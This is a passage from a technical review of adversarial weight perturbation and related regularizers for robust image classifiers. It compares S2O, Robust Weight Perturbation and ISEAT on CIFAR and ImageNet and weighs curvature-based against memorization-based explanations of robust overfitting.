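| Trace penalty | 61.7 | 32.8 | 42.2 | 48.8 |

On CIFAR, the trace penalty and AWP differed by less than a point, which could be due to chance. On ImageNet, the trace penalty gained 3.2 and 4.7 points, while AWP made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues tuned each method's own settings, including AWP's limit on perturbation size, but chose the shared settings to suit unregularized TRADES.

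With TRADES, the trace penalty raised the larger ImageNet network's robustness from 40.9% to 48.9% but lowered its ordinary accuracy (on unaltered images) from 77.8% to 70.1%. Giving less weight to the robustness part of the TRADES loss raised ordinary accuracy to 78.7% and reduced robustness to 46.7%. AWP reached 43.2% robustness and only 68.5% ordinary accuracy.

The trace penalty also slowed training less than AWP did. Training a ViT-L16 on CIFAR-10 took about 6% longer per image with the penalty and 49% longer with AWP, which also needed 36% more memory. The comparison includes no network trained with both, so it doesn't show whether their gains add up. It also lists only test robustness, so it is unclear how much the penalty narrows the gap between training and test robustness.

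### Penalizing correlations between weights

Earlier bounds assume that the noise in each weight is independent of the noise in every other. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training with Second-Order Statistics of Weights*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2022) instead allow correlations within a layer and then train the network to reduce them. They call the method second-order statistics optimization (S2O).

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, give a tighter version of the bound. It applies to the network with its exact weights, and it fixes the list of possible noise sizes in advance, so it avoids two of the problems with Wu and colleagues' argument. For a ReLU network with $m$ layers and attacks of L2 length up to $\epsilon$, the robust error on new images is at most the share of training images that the attacked network fails to classify correctly by a margin of $\mu$, plus a term of order

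$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2c^2\,\Phi - \sum_l \ln\det R_l + \ln(mn/\delta)}{\mu^2 n}}$$

$B$ is the largest length of an image, $R_l$ is the correlation matrix of the noise in layer $l$, and $c$ depends on the network's size. $\Phi$ grows with the weights and with the correlations between the rows and between the columns of each layer's noise.

For two weights with correlation $r$, the determinant of $R$ is $1-r^2$, so $-\ln\det R$ is zero when they are uncorrelated, 0.29 when $r = 0.5$, and 1.66 when $r = 0.9$. Lower correlations therefore make the bound smaller, which motivates S2O.

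This reasoning has a gap, because PAC-Bayes theory lets the analyst choose any noise distribution, whatever the network's weights. Uncorrelated noise minimizes both correlation terms, so the analyst can get the smaller bound by choosing it, without retraining the network. Correlated noise could give a better bound if it followed the flat directions of the loss, but this proof uses only the size of the noise, not its effect on the loss.

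The bound is also probably vacuous. $\Phi$ contains the product of the squared spectral norms of all the layers, where a layer's spectral norm is the most it can stretch its input. If 18 layers each have a spectral norm of 2, the square root of this product, divided by the square root of 50,000, is already about 1,200. The 2022 version had another factor for the attack method, and this factor also grew with the spectral norms. The 2026 version removes it by using a later result by Xiao and colleagues.

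#### From the bound to a penalty

Jin and colleagues can't compute the bound's correlation terms during training, so they replace the determinant and the spectral norms with the sum of the squared entries of $R$. They prove that this moves the terms in the right direction when all the correlations are equal, and check other cases by simulation.

They estimate $R$ from the inverse of the Hessian, assuming that weights vary most where the loss is flattest. The Hessian of a layer with 1,000 units would take up several terabytes, so they approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices and keep only the one that depends on the layer's input features. They invert this matrix, rescale the diagonal of the inverse to 1, and use the sum of its squared entries as the penalty. They compute the penalty only at the last layer, for both the unaltered and the attacked images.

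In effect, S2O discourages the features from carrying overlapping information. The penalty for two features is 2 if they are uncorrelated and 2.5 if their correlation is 0.5. Jin and colleagues used both the Hessian estimate and a separate method that samples noisy versions of the network to confirm that training with S2O reduced the correlations in the weights.

#### S2O alone

On a PreAct ResNet-18, S2O raised PGD-20 robustness from 52.77% to 55.11% on CIFAR-10, from 28.02% to 30.58% on CIFAR-100, and from 60.91% to 64.83% on SVHN. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose on all three datasets. Each epoch took about 19% longer on CIFAR-10.

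Jin and colleagues also measured training robustness on CIFAR-10 at several penalty strengths, which makes it possible to split the narrowing of the gap into its two parts:

| Penalty strength | Training robustness, PGD-20 (%) | Test robustness, PGD-20 (%) | Gap (points) | Narrowing from lower training robustness (points) | Narrowing from higher test robustness (points) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
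| 0 (plain) | 62.33 | 52.77 | 9.56 | – | – | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 61.99 | 53.82 | 8.17 | 0.34 | 1.05 | 48.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.50 | 55.11 | 6.39 | 0.83 | 2.34 | 48.3 |
| 0.2 | 60.27 | 54.59 | 5.68 | 2.06 | 1.82 | 47.8 |
| 0.3 | 59.36 | 54.24 | 5.12 | 2.97 | 1.47 | 46.5 |
| 0.4 | 58.41 | 52.92 | 5.49 | 3.92 | 0.15 | 46.7 |

At a strength of 0.1, about three quarters of the narrowing in the gap comes from higher test robustness, but at 0.4 almost all of it comes from lower training robustness. The plain network's test score matches the best checkpoint in Wu and colleagues' experiments, so these results probably describe early-stopped networks. That would explain why the gap starts out so small, and it means the split between test gains and training losses isn't directly comparable with the one for AWP at the end of training.

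S2O gains less under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. At a strength of 0.1, it gains 2.34 points under PGD-20 but 1.2 under AutoAttack. At 0.3, the gap measured with PGD-20 is the smallest in the table, yet S2O loses 0.6 points under AutoAttack while still gaining 1.47 under PGD-20.

#### S2O with AWP

Jin and colleagues also added S2O to TRADES, with and without AWP. These are the AutoAttack results:

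| Dataset and network | TRADES (%) | With S2O (%) | With AWP (%) | With both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.6 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 52.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 52.7 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 26.9 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 29.9 |

AWP improves robustness more than S2O does in every row. Adding S2O to AWP changes robustness by 0.7, −0.3 and 1.4 points. The standard deviation over three runs was below 0.4 points, so only the CIFAR-100 gain is clearly larger than the variation between runs. The combination improves accuracy on unaltered images more consistently, by 1.0 to 3.9 points over AWP alone.

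Wang and colleagues tested S2O on their vision transformers, with uneven results. With plain adversarial training, S2O lost 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the ViT-L16. On ImageNet, it made no difference with the smaller transformer and gained 2.1 points with the larger one. Jin and colleagues' own experiments with smaller transformers showed gains of 0.6 and 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 and 3.4 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also fine-tuned published networks with S2O for five epochs on generated images and gained 0.2 to 0.4 points. That gain is measured against the published scores, so the additional training may account for some of it.

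## What does the perturbation change in the course of training?

After the learning rate drops, the adversarial loss of a network trained without AWP curves more and more sharply in weight space, and the gradients vary more between batches. AWP limits both increases. Xu and Zhang measured these changes epoch by epoch and based a theory of robust overfitting on them. The theory explains well why overfitting begins at low learning rates, but explains less convincingly why networks whose loss curves more sharply do worse on new images. A rival account based on memorization explains many of the same observations.

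### The learning rate limits the curvature

Gradient descent can't converge to a minimum whose curvature is too high for its learning rate. Suppose a single weight has its minimum at zero, with curvature $\lambda$. Each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the weight by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the weight converges only if $\lambda$ is below $2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, that limit is 20. At $\lambda = 19$ the factor is −0.9, so each step carries the weight across the minimum to a point slightly closer to it. At $\lambda = 21$ the factor is −1.1, and after 50 steps the weight is 117 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

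Adversarial training usually adds momentum, which carries over a fraction $\kappa$ of the previous update:

$$v_{t+1} = \kappa v_t + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, v_{t+1}$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient on the current batch. For a single weight, the pair $(w, v)$ grows or shrinks by factors $z$ that solve $z^2 - (1+\kappa-\eta\lambda)z + \kappa = 0$. The weight diverges once one of these factors passes −1, and setting $z=-1$ gives the limit

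$$\lambda < \frac{2(1+\kappa)}{\eta}$$

With the usual momentum of 0.9, the three stages of a standard 200-epoch run have these limits:

| Stage | Learning rate | Largest stable curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Before epoch 100 | 0.1 | 38 |
| Epochs 100 to 149 | 0.01 | 380 |
| From epoch 150 | 0.001 | 3,800 |

Each drop therefore allows solutions ten times as sharp as before. In ordinary training, networks do become sharper when the limit rises. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained on all the images at once and saw the largest Hessian eigenvalue climb to the limit and hover there. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, the eigenvalue immediately began climbing towards the new limit.

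Training on small batches keeps the curvature lower. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured each batch's curvature along its own gradient. With small batches and momentum, the average of these measurements levelled off near $2(1-\kappa)/\eta$, which is 2, 20 and 200 for the three learning rates above. Much practical CIFAR-10 training lies between this level and the upper limit. The experiments used a squared loss and unaltered images, but their results suggest that 38, 380 and 3,800 are ceilings rather than predictions. Both levels rise tenfold when the learning rate falls tenfold.

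The limit also helps explain why Rice and colleagues' SVHN run overfitted before any drop in the learning rate. The run started at a learning rate of 0.01, which allowed a curvature of up to 380 from the beginning. Smoother schedules raise the limit gradually, which is consistent with robust error rising more slowly under them.

### Measuring curvature and noise

Xu and Zhang trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with unaltered images, with plain adversarial training, and with AWP. The network's full Hessian would fill about 500 terabytes, so they estimated only its 20 largest eigenvalues. They used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian until it lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. Automatic differentiation can compute these products without storing the matrix. They ran 30 iterations per direction and averaged the loss over 128 batches. They measured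 the noise as the variation in those batches' gradients along the same 20 directions.

Under plain adversarial training, curvature and noise stayed small until the first learning-rate drop and then increased. Between epochs 100 and 150, the leading eigenvalues grew about fourfold and the noise variance about twofold, while robustness rose on the training images and fell on the test images. The top eigenvalue kept growing after the second learning-rate drop.

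In ordinary training, the loss also became sharper at a learning rate of 0.01, but at 0.001 the curvature and noise fell almost to zero. Cohen and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to the network's growing confidence in the correct classes. An adversarially trained network is rarely that confident on attacked images, which may partly explain why ordinary and adversarial training differ here.

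### The curvature-weighted variance

Random batches make the weights jitter around a central point. Xu and Zhang treat this jitter as the posterior in a PAC-Bayesian bound, so the distribution comes from training rather than from noise added afterwards. They assume the loss is quadratic near the central point, the weights follow a Gaussian distribution, and curvature and gradient noise have the same principal directions. Their checks support the last assumption for adversarial training and AWP, but less so late in ordinary training.

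If $\lambda_i$ is the curvature along direction $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the weights and $c_i$ the variance of the gradient noise, the jitter raises the loss by $\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i\sigma_i^2$. They call this sum the curvature-weighted variance. Once the jitter has settled into a steady pattern,

$$\lambda_i\sigma_i^2 = \frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{c_i}{2-\eta\lambda_i/(1+\kappa)}$$

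This example uses made-up starting values for one direction, followed by the growth that Xu and Zhang measured:

| Time | $\eta$ | $\lambda$ | $c$ | $\lambda\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first drop | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.68 |
| After the drop, once the jitter settles | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Epoch 150, before the second drop | 0.01 | 40 | 2 | 0.11 |

Similarly, test robustness improves sharply after the drop and then declines. Xu and Zhang conclude that the growing variance causes robust overfitting.

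Under the formula, curvature matters less here than their explanation suggests. The weights also vary less in steeper directions, so $\lambda$ mostly cancels out of the product $\lambda\sigma^2$. In the example, quadrupling the curvature alone raises the product by 9%, while doubling the noise alone raises it by 100%. Curvature becomes important only near the stability limit. With the limit at 380, raising the curvature from 90 to 360 would multiply the product by 14.5. Andreyev and colleagues' results suggest that curvature often stays well below the limit when training with batches.

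More fundamentally, growth in the curvature-weighted variance can't explain a widening gap between training and test loss, because the PAC-Bayesian bound includes that variance in the training loss, not in the allowance added to it. The main part of the allowance is $-\frac{1}{2\beta}\sum_i\ln\sigma_i^2$, where $\beta$ is about 224 here. This term jumps when the learning rate drops, just as test robustness improves, and then stays roughly constant while test robustness declines.

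Xu and Zhang argue that this jump is too small to offset the fall in variance. That may be true of the 20 directions they measured, where a tenfold fall in $\sigma_i^2$ adds about 0.1 to the bound. If the variance fell tenfold in all 11.2 million directions, the bound would rise by about 58,000. They present the 20-direction sums as a guide to trends, not estimates of the whole bound. But their reason for ignoring the other directions holds only if those directions change little, which is doubtful when the learning rate changes tenfold.

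Xu and Zhang's experiments with batch size also fit the explanation poorly. Going from 64 to 256 images per batch greatly reduced the noise and left the curvature about the same, so the curvature-weighted variance should have fallen. Yet larger batches overfitted more. Xu and Zhang attribute this to the logarithmic term instead, but their explanation is hard to refute when they can use it to attribute overfitting to either too much noise or too little.

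### What AWP changes, and whether it underfits

With $\gamma = 0.01$, AWP suppressed the late growth of both the leading eigenvalues and the noise. Even the 20th eigenvalue stayed about constant. AWP therefore limited the curvature-weighted variance, which is how Xu and Zhang explain its better generalization.

However, the training loss stayed high, and the gap between two other terms in the bound grew during training. These "bias" terms depend on the slope $g$ of the loss at the central point. In the steady state, they add up to $-\tfrac12 g^\top H^{-1}g$, which is the change in a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$ after one ideal step. For example, with a slope of 2 and a curvature of 10, that step would lower the loss by 0.2. Xu and Zhang interpret the growing gap as a sign of underfitting. In their view, AWP penalizes curvature so heavily that the network doesn't fully fit its training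 images.

The high training loss is good evidence of a looser fit and is consistent with the higher robust training error in Stutz and colleagues' replication. The drift is weaker evidence because AWP minimizes the loss at the shifted weights, so it can settle where the loss at the original weights still has a nonzero gradient. The equations for the jitter also assume that each update uses the gradient at the current weights, whereas AWP uses the gradient at the shifted ones.

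Fitting the training images less closely does harm only if a closer fit would also have helped on new images. At large perturbation sizes, it probably would have, because *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the best test robustness falls significantly as the weight perturbation grows. Xu and Zhang suggest penalizing curvature selectively, leaving out the directions that robust features need, but leave such a method to future work.

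### Does a robust network need some steep directions?

The suggestion rests on a proposition that adversarial loss can become very low only if some Hessian eigenvalues are large. For a small attack of L2 length $\epsilon$, the adversarial loss is approximately

$$\rho(w) \approx L(w) + \frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|h_i\|, \qquad h_i = \nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x_i),y_i)$$

where $L$ is the loss on unaltered images and $h_i$ says how strongly the loss on image $i$ responds to each pixel. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights adds this term to the ordinary Hessian:

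$$\frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{J_i^\top J_i}{\|h_i\|}, \qquad J_i = \nabla_w h_i$$

It is never negative, and it grows as $\|h_i\|$ shrinks, which is what adversarial training aims for. Xu and Zhang add that robust features are common to many images, so the contributions of different images align and produce a few very large eigenvalues.

The proof drops a negative correction as negligible, but the correction can cancel the extra term completely. Suppose $h = (3w, 4w)$ for one positive weight $w$. The length of $h$ is $5w$, which is linear in $w$ and so has no curvature, but the retained term gives a curvature of $5/w$. The two terms cancel whenever a change in the weights alters the length of $h$ but not its direction. Later in the proof, Xu and Zhang use an approximation for a well-fitted network with a single output score that allows only such changes. For L-infinity attacks, the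 kind used in their experiments, the extra term counts only pixels where the slope is exactly zero.

The measurements better support the idea that robustness comes with steep directions in the loss landscape. Adversarially trained networks had much larger top eigenvalues than ordinary ones, and both Liu and colleagues and Yamada and colleagues found sharper landscapes at larger attack bounds. But Stutz and colleagues' network trained with extra unlabelled images was both flatter and more robust than their AWP network. Steep directions may therefore come with fitting a small training set very closely rather than with robustness on new images.

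### Robust overfitting as memorization

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, describe adversarial training as a game between the attack, which raises the loss, and the trainer, which lowers it. The two balance at a high learning rate. Lowering the rate lets the trainer fit finer details, and the network begins to memorize the attacks.

Suppose that PGD alters a training photograph of a dog until the network classifies it as a cat. It does this by adding a faint pattern that the network associates with cats, a "non-robust feature" that helps to predict the class but is easy to change. The photograph is still labeled "dog". The network can fit many such examples at a learning rate of 0.01 but not at 0.1, and in fitting them it learns to treat some faint cat patterns as evidence for a dog. A test photograph of a cat is then easier to attack, because strengthening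 patterns typical of cats can now change the prediction to "dog".

Several experiments support this explanation. Wang and colleagues collected attacked training images that the network got wrong at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions of it. With a constant learning rate, later versions classified fewer than 25% correctly, and robust overfitting never appeared. When the learning rate was dropped, later versions classified most of the images correctly. Errors on test images also changed as predicted. If the network had often mistaken attacked training images of dogs for cats before the drop, it mistook more attacked test images of cats for dogs afterward. Without a drop, there was almost no such correlation.

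If the trainer has become too strong, either weakening it or strengthening the attack should help. Wang and colleagues class AWP among the methods that weaken the trainer. Their own method, ReBAT, cuts the learning rate by less than the usual factor of ten and penalizes differences between the network's predictions and those of a weight-averaged copy. They chose the best checkpoint on 1,000 separate images, so these AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 avoid the selection problem in Wu and colleagues' tests:

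| Training method | ResNet-18, best (%) | ResNet-18, last (%) | Wide ResNet, best (%) | Wide ResNet, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.51 | 42.31 | 51.94 | 45.87 |
| Weight averaging | 49.89 | 43.83 | 52.65 | 46.34 |
| Weight averaging, rate cut by a factor of 1.5 | 50.81 | 50.58 | – | – |
| AWP | 50.09 | 49.85 | 53.32 | 53.38 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 | 54.78 | 54.80 |

AWP improves robustness over early-stopped plain adversarial training by 2.58 points on the smaller network and 1.38 on the larger one. On the smaller network, weight averaging with a smaller learning-rate cut does at least as well without perturbing the weights. ReBAT narrowed the gap between training and test robustness from about 35 points to 9, and roughly 10 points of that reduction came from higher test robustness.

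Strengthening the training attack also reduced the decline in robustness. With weight averaging and the usual tenfold cut in the learning rate, robustness under AutoAttack fell by 6.06 points after the best checkpoint. Raising the attack's bound from 8/255 to 12/255 after the cut reduced this decline to 3.33 points and raised the best robustness from 49.89% to 50.99%. A bound of 16/255 reduced the decline to 1.05 points, but accuracy on unaltered images at the best checkpoint fell from 83.50% to 69.51%.

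### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict that overfitting follows a drop in the learning rate, that a gentler drop helps, and that AWP helps. They may describe the same process, since the loss could become steep because the model memorizes odd examples. Telling them apart requires cases where curvature and memorization move in opposite directions.

Strengthening the attack after the learning rate drop might raise curvature while reducing overfitting. Xu and Zhang found that larger bounds raise curvature, while Wang and colleagues found that a larger bound late in training reduces overfitting. Measuring Hessian eigenvalues during such runs would test this directly. If curvature rises while overfitting shrinks, curvature can't be the main cause of overfitting. If curvature falls, both explanations remain possible.

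Training with a large bound from the start offers a similar test. In runs with bounds up to 20/255, Wang and colleagues found that overfitting is worst near 10/255 and then weakens, which they attribute to stronger attacks being too hard to memorize. Xu and Zhang tested bounds up to 12/255 and report higher curvature and worse test robustness as the bound grows. But a larger bound also makes the test attack stronger, so lower robustness doesn't necessarily mean more overfitting. It would be more informative to measure curvature and the drop in robustness from the best to the last checkpoint at 16/255 and 20/255. The accounts agree at smaller bounds, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also found that overfitting gets worse as the bound rises from 2/255 to 8/255.

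Some existing results somewhat favor the memorization account over the curvature account. Only the memorization account predicts which classes the network will confuse. Larger batches overfit more in Xu and Zhang's experiments, possibly because their less noisy gradients make memorization easier. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that robust overfitting also appears with Muon, an optimizer that transforms its updates differently from momentum SGD. The stability limit $2(1+\kappa)/\eta$ doesn't apply to Muon, although a different one might.

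The most useful experiment would be to repeat the class-confusion test on a network trained with AWP. Wang and colleagues ran the test on ReBAT and found that the strong correlation between training and test confusions disappeared. If the correlation persisted under AWP while the curvature stayed low, AWP would be improving robustness by some means other than preventing this kind of memorization.

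## Which training examples and layers should the perturbation target?

AWP computes its weight perturbation from the average loss over a batch and moves every layer by the same fraction of its norm. Several later methods focus on particular training examples or layers instead. The two main methods that select examples beat AWP by about 1 to 2 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but they select different kinds of examples, and in one of them the selection itself adds only about 0.3 points. Layer-Aware AWP perturbs the early layers most and addresses a different problem, the sudden collapse of adversarial training with one-step attacks, which plain AWP doesn't prevent.

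### Perturbing the weights only for low-loss examples

AWP seems to underfit its training images, so some of its perturbation may do more harm than good. In *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, Chaojian Yu and colleagues looked for the harmful part by grouping the attacked training images by loss:

$$\mathrm{LSC}[p,q] = \{x' : p \le \ell(f_w(x'),y) \le q\}$$

They call this criterion the Loss Stationary Condition. It requires only that an image's loss lie between $p$ and $q$, and does not involve stationary points.

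In one experiment, a PreAct ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10 several times, each time with the weight perturbation computed only from images whose loss fell within one range. Perturbations computed from low-loss images were enough to eliminate robust overfitting. Perturbations computed from high-loss images did not stop it and also made the network less robust.

The earlier two-input example suggests why. AWP's shift raised the loss on the misclassified input but slightly lowered it on the correctly classified one. A shift that makes an easy input easier does nothing to stop the network from fitting that input too closely. If we compute the shift only from inputs with a loss below 0.5, it becomes $-(0.158, 0.158)$. The loss on the easy input rises from 0.201 to 0.232, while that on the hard one falls from 0.974 to 0.879. The average falls from 0.588 to 0.555, so this shift is no longer a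 worst case for the batch.

Yu and colleagues' method, Robust Weight Perturbation, applies this idea with a loss threshold $c_{\min}$:

1. PGD-10 attacks the images as usual.
2. The trainer selects the images whose loss at the current shifted weights is at most $c_{\min}$. If there are none, the weight perturbation stops.
3. The trainer adds the gradient of the selected images' loss to the shift $v$, then rescales $v$ to length $\gamma\|w\|$.
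4. After up to ten rounds of the previous two steps, the trainer computes the gradient on all the images at $w+v$ and applies it to the original weights.

The loss threshold is 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 4.0 for CIFAR-100. A loss of 1.7 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 18%, and a loss of 4.0 means 1.8%. The method therefore excludes only images that the network gets badly wrong. It reduces to plain adversarial training when the threshold is zero and to AWP when the threshold is infinite.

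Early in training, most losses are above the threshold, so the method perturbs the weights little or not at all. Because of the rescaling, the shift is either full length or zero, so the threshold controls only when the weights move and in which direction.

If all ten rounds run, each update takes 75% more passes through the network than with AWP. The extra rounds seem to help, unlike in AWP, since test robustness increased with the number of rounds up to about seven.

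### Does the gain hold under AutoAttack?

Under PGD-20, Robust Weight Perturbation raised the best checkpoint of a PreAct ResNet-18 from AWP's 55.54% to 58.55% on CIFAR-10, from 59.49% to 61.15% on SVHN, and from 30.89% to 31.17% on CIFAR-100. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* also gives results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 under stronger attacks. C&W is an attack that compares the score of the correct class with the highest other score, instead of using the cross-entropy:

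| Training method | Unaltered (%) | PGD-20 (%) | C&W (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.52 | 55.47 | 54.51 | 52.18 |
| With AWP | 85.67 | 58.57 | 55.78 | 53.63 |
| With Robust Weight Perturbation | 86.86 | 62.87 | 56.62 | 54.61 |
| TRADES | 84.42 | 56.05 | 53.67 | 52.64 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.55 | 59.20 | 55.92 | 55.32 |
| TRADES with Robust Weight Perturbation | 86.14 | 60.45 | 58.07 | 57.20 |

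With plain adversarial training, the gain over AWP shrinks from 4.30 points under PGD-20 to 0.98 under AutoAttack. The change of loss function explains the difference, since the gain under C&W is only 0.84 points. The number of attack steps doesn't, because accuracy under PGD is 62.87% with both 20 and 100 steps. Most of the improvement under PGD therefore seems to be specific to attacks that use the cross-entropy, as with MART.

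With TRADES, the gain is larger under AutoAttack (1.88 points) than under PGD-20 (1.25 points). The method also improves accuracy on unaltered images by 1.2 to 1.6 points over AWP. These gains are probably slightly overestimated, because Yu and colleagues chose the threshold based on test robustness on CIFAR-10.

### Why low-loss examples might cause overfitting

The same group developed the idea in another 2022 method, Minimum Loss Constrained Adversarial Training (MLCAT). Their 2023 paper, *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Yu, Shi and colleagues), describes MLCAT as increasing the loss on low-loss attacked images to keep the network from fitting them. The method followed an experiment in which removing such images from training prevented robust overfitting.

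In 2023, Yu, Shi and colleagues tested whether robust overfitting comes from the training images or from the attacks on them. They trained three copies of a PreAct ResNet-18 in the same way until epoch 100. After that, they trained the first as before, left out every image with an adversarial loss below 1.5 for the second, and kept those images but didn't attack them for the third. Robust overfitting was much weaker in the second network but remained severe in the other two, so the researchers concluded that it comes from the low-loss images themselves.

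One objection to this conclusion is that training on unaltered images can itself lower robustness, so the third network may have declined for a different reason from the first. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, which introduced MART, weakens this objection because it found that leaving correctly classified images unaltered did little harm.

Yu and colleagues explain the result with "non-effective features", patterns that withstand attack on the training images but not on new ones. As the network fits its training images more closely, it treats training and test images more differently and learns more of these features. It has fitted low-loss images best, so they contribute most.

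GAIRAT, a method from 2020, also reduces robust overfitting, even though it treats low-loss images in the opposite way to MLCAT. GAIRAT gives these images less weight in training, while MLCAT raises their loss so that the network keeps learning from them. Yu and colleagues argue that GAIRAT makes non-effective features matter less and MLCAT prevents them from forming. But a method can reduce overfitting without producing a robust network. *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* (Li and Spratling, 2025) lists GAIRAT at 40.30% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 13 points below plain adversarial training.

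Other researchers attribute overfitting to hard images. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points to two methods that reduce it by keeping the network from fitting them. One attacks hard images with a smaller bound. The other adjusts the training targets and gives the hardest tenth of the images a weight of about 0.4, compared with nearly 1 for the easiest tenth.

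The two explanations may partly describe the same images at different times. After the learning rate drops, once the network has memorized hard images, their loss is low and Robust Weight Perturbation starts to use them to compute the weight shift. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could group the low-loss images by their loss before the drop and compute the weight shift from one group at a time. If the formerly hard images alone were enough to stop overfitting, memorization would be the better explanation.

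*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, applies a loss constraint to the attack on the images. It lets the size of the input perturbation vary with the state of training and reports a substantial improvement over standard adversarial training.

### Smoothing more for vulnerable examples

Li and Spratling sort images by vulnerability, measured as the rise in an image's loss under a PGD attack. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the most vulnerable tenth of the training images grew more vulnerable, while attacks eventually lowered the loss slightly on the least vulnerable tenth. They call this a "robust shortcut" because training can lower the average adversarial loss by sacrificing robustness on some images to improve it on others.

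At the best checkpoint, PGD still fooled the network on about 20% of the training images. About half of the images withstood a perturbation twice the allowed size. Around 14% kept their predicted label however far the researchers moved them in the direction of the attack, even when a person could no longer recognize them.

Vulnerability already varies less between training images with AWP. The share of images whose loss rises by at least 1 under attack was 12.4% with plain adversarial training and 5.5% with AWP. Li and Spratling reduced it to 0.1% by fine-tuning a trained network with an extra penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. This raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 51.78% to 55.95%, compared with 54.68% for AWP.

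Their full method, Instance-adaptive Smoothness Enhanced Adversarial Training (ISEAT), computes the same weight shift $v$ as AWP and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i\big) + \lambda\, a_i\,\big\|f_{w+v}(x_i') - f_w(x_i)\big\|^2\Big], \qquad a_i = 1-\frac{r_i}{m}$$

The penalty compares the network's class scores $f$ for the attacked image at the shifted weights with those for the unaltered image at the original weights. TRADES with AWP makes a similar comparison, but uses the shifted weights for both images. The rank $r_i$ is 0 for the image whose loss rises most under the combined perturbation, so in a batch of 128 the weight $a_i$ falls from 1 for the most vulnerable image to 1/128 for the least vulnerable. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the penalty starts only after the first drop in the learning rate, because at a high learning rate the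 penalty made the network less accurate and less robust.

To see what each part contributes, Li and Spratling fine-tuned the same WideResNet-34-10 for 40 epochs in several ways. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Unaltered (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.90 | 53.42 | – |
| Penalty without weight perturbation | 84.10 | 54.50 | 6% |
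| AWP | 86.04 | 55.26 | 9% |
| Both, all images weighted equally | 85.15 | 56.20 | – |
| Both, weighted by vulnerability (ISEAT) | 85.63 | 56.46 | 18% |

ISEAT is 1.20 points more robust than AWP, but 0.94 of those points come from its penalty with every example weighted equally. Weighting examples by vulnerability, the main idea behind the method, adds only 0.26 points, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.19 over three runs.

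On other datasets, Li and Spratling compare ISEAT with plain adversarial training but not with AWP alone. Under AutoAttack, ISEAT improved accuracy over plain adversarial training by 3.05 points on CIFAR-100 and 6.56 on SVHN. On Tiny ImageNet, the improvement was 2.38 points at the best checkpoint and 7.90 at the end of training. ISEAT's own accuracy fell only 0.39 points from its best checkpoint to the end of training.

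### Where the two rules disagree

Li and Spratling argue that Robust Weight Perturbation has it backwards, because images that are hard to attack are already over-regularized and need less perturbation, not more. But loss and vulnerability are different quantities. These made-up examples show how each method would treat four images:

| Loss, unaltered | Loss, attacked | Rise | Robust Weight Perturbation | ISEAT |
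|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | included | low weight |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | included | high weight |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | ignored | highest weight |
| 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 | ignored | low weight |

Under all the methods, the second image is worth targeting, since the network classifies it correctly only when there is no attack. The fourth is hardly worth targeting, since the network misclassifies it with or without an attack. The methods differ on the first and third.

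The disagreement is also fairly indirect, and the two choices could both be right, because the methods adjust different things. Robust Weight Perturbation changes the direction of the weight shift. ISEAT keeps AWP's shift and changes how strongly training penalizes unstable outputs.

Published scores support ISEAT less clearly than Li and Spratling suggest. In their main comparison, ISEAT scores 56.54% under AutoAttack, ahead of 54.61% for Robust Weight Perturbation and 54.04% for AWP, but the comparison omits the versions of those two methods that use TRADES. Those versions are the fairer comparison because ISEAT has a TRADES-like penalty. TRADES with AWP reached 56.17% in Wu and colleagues' tests, and TRADES with Robust Weight Perturbation reached 57.20% in Yu and colleagues', with about the same accuracy on unaltered images as ISEAT. These experiments used different training code, so differences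 of half a point mean little.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training requires much less computation if the attack uses a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

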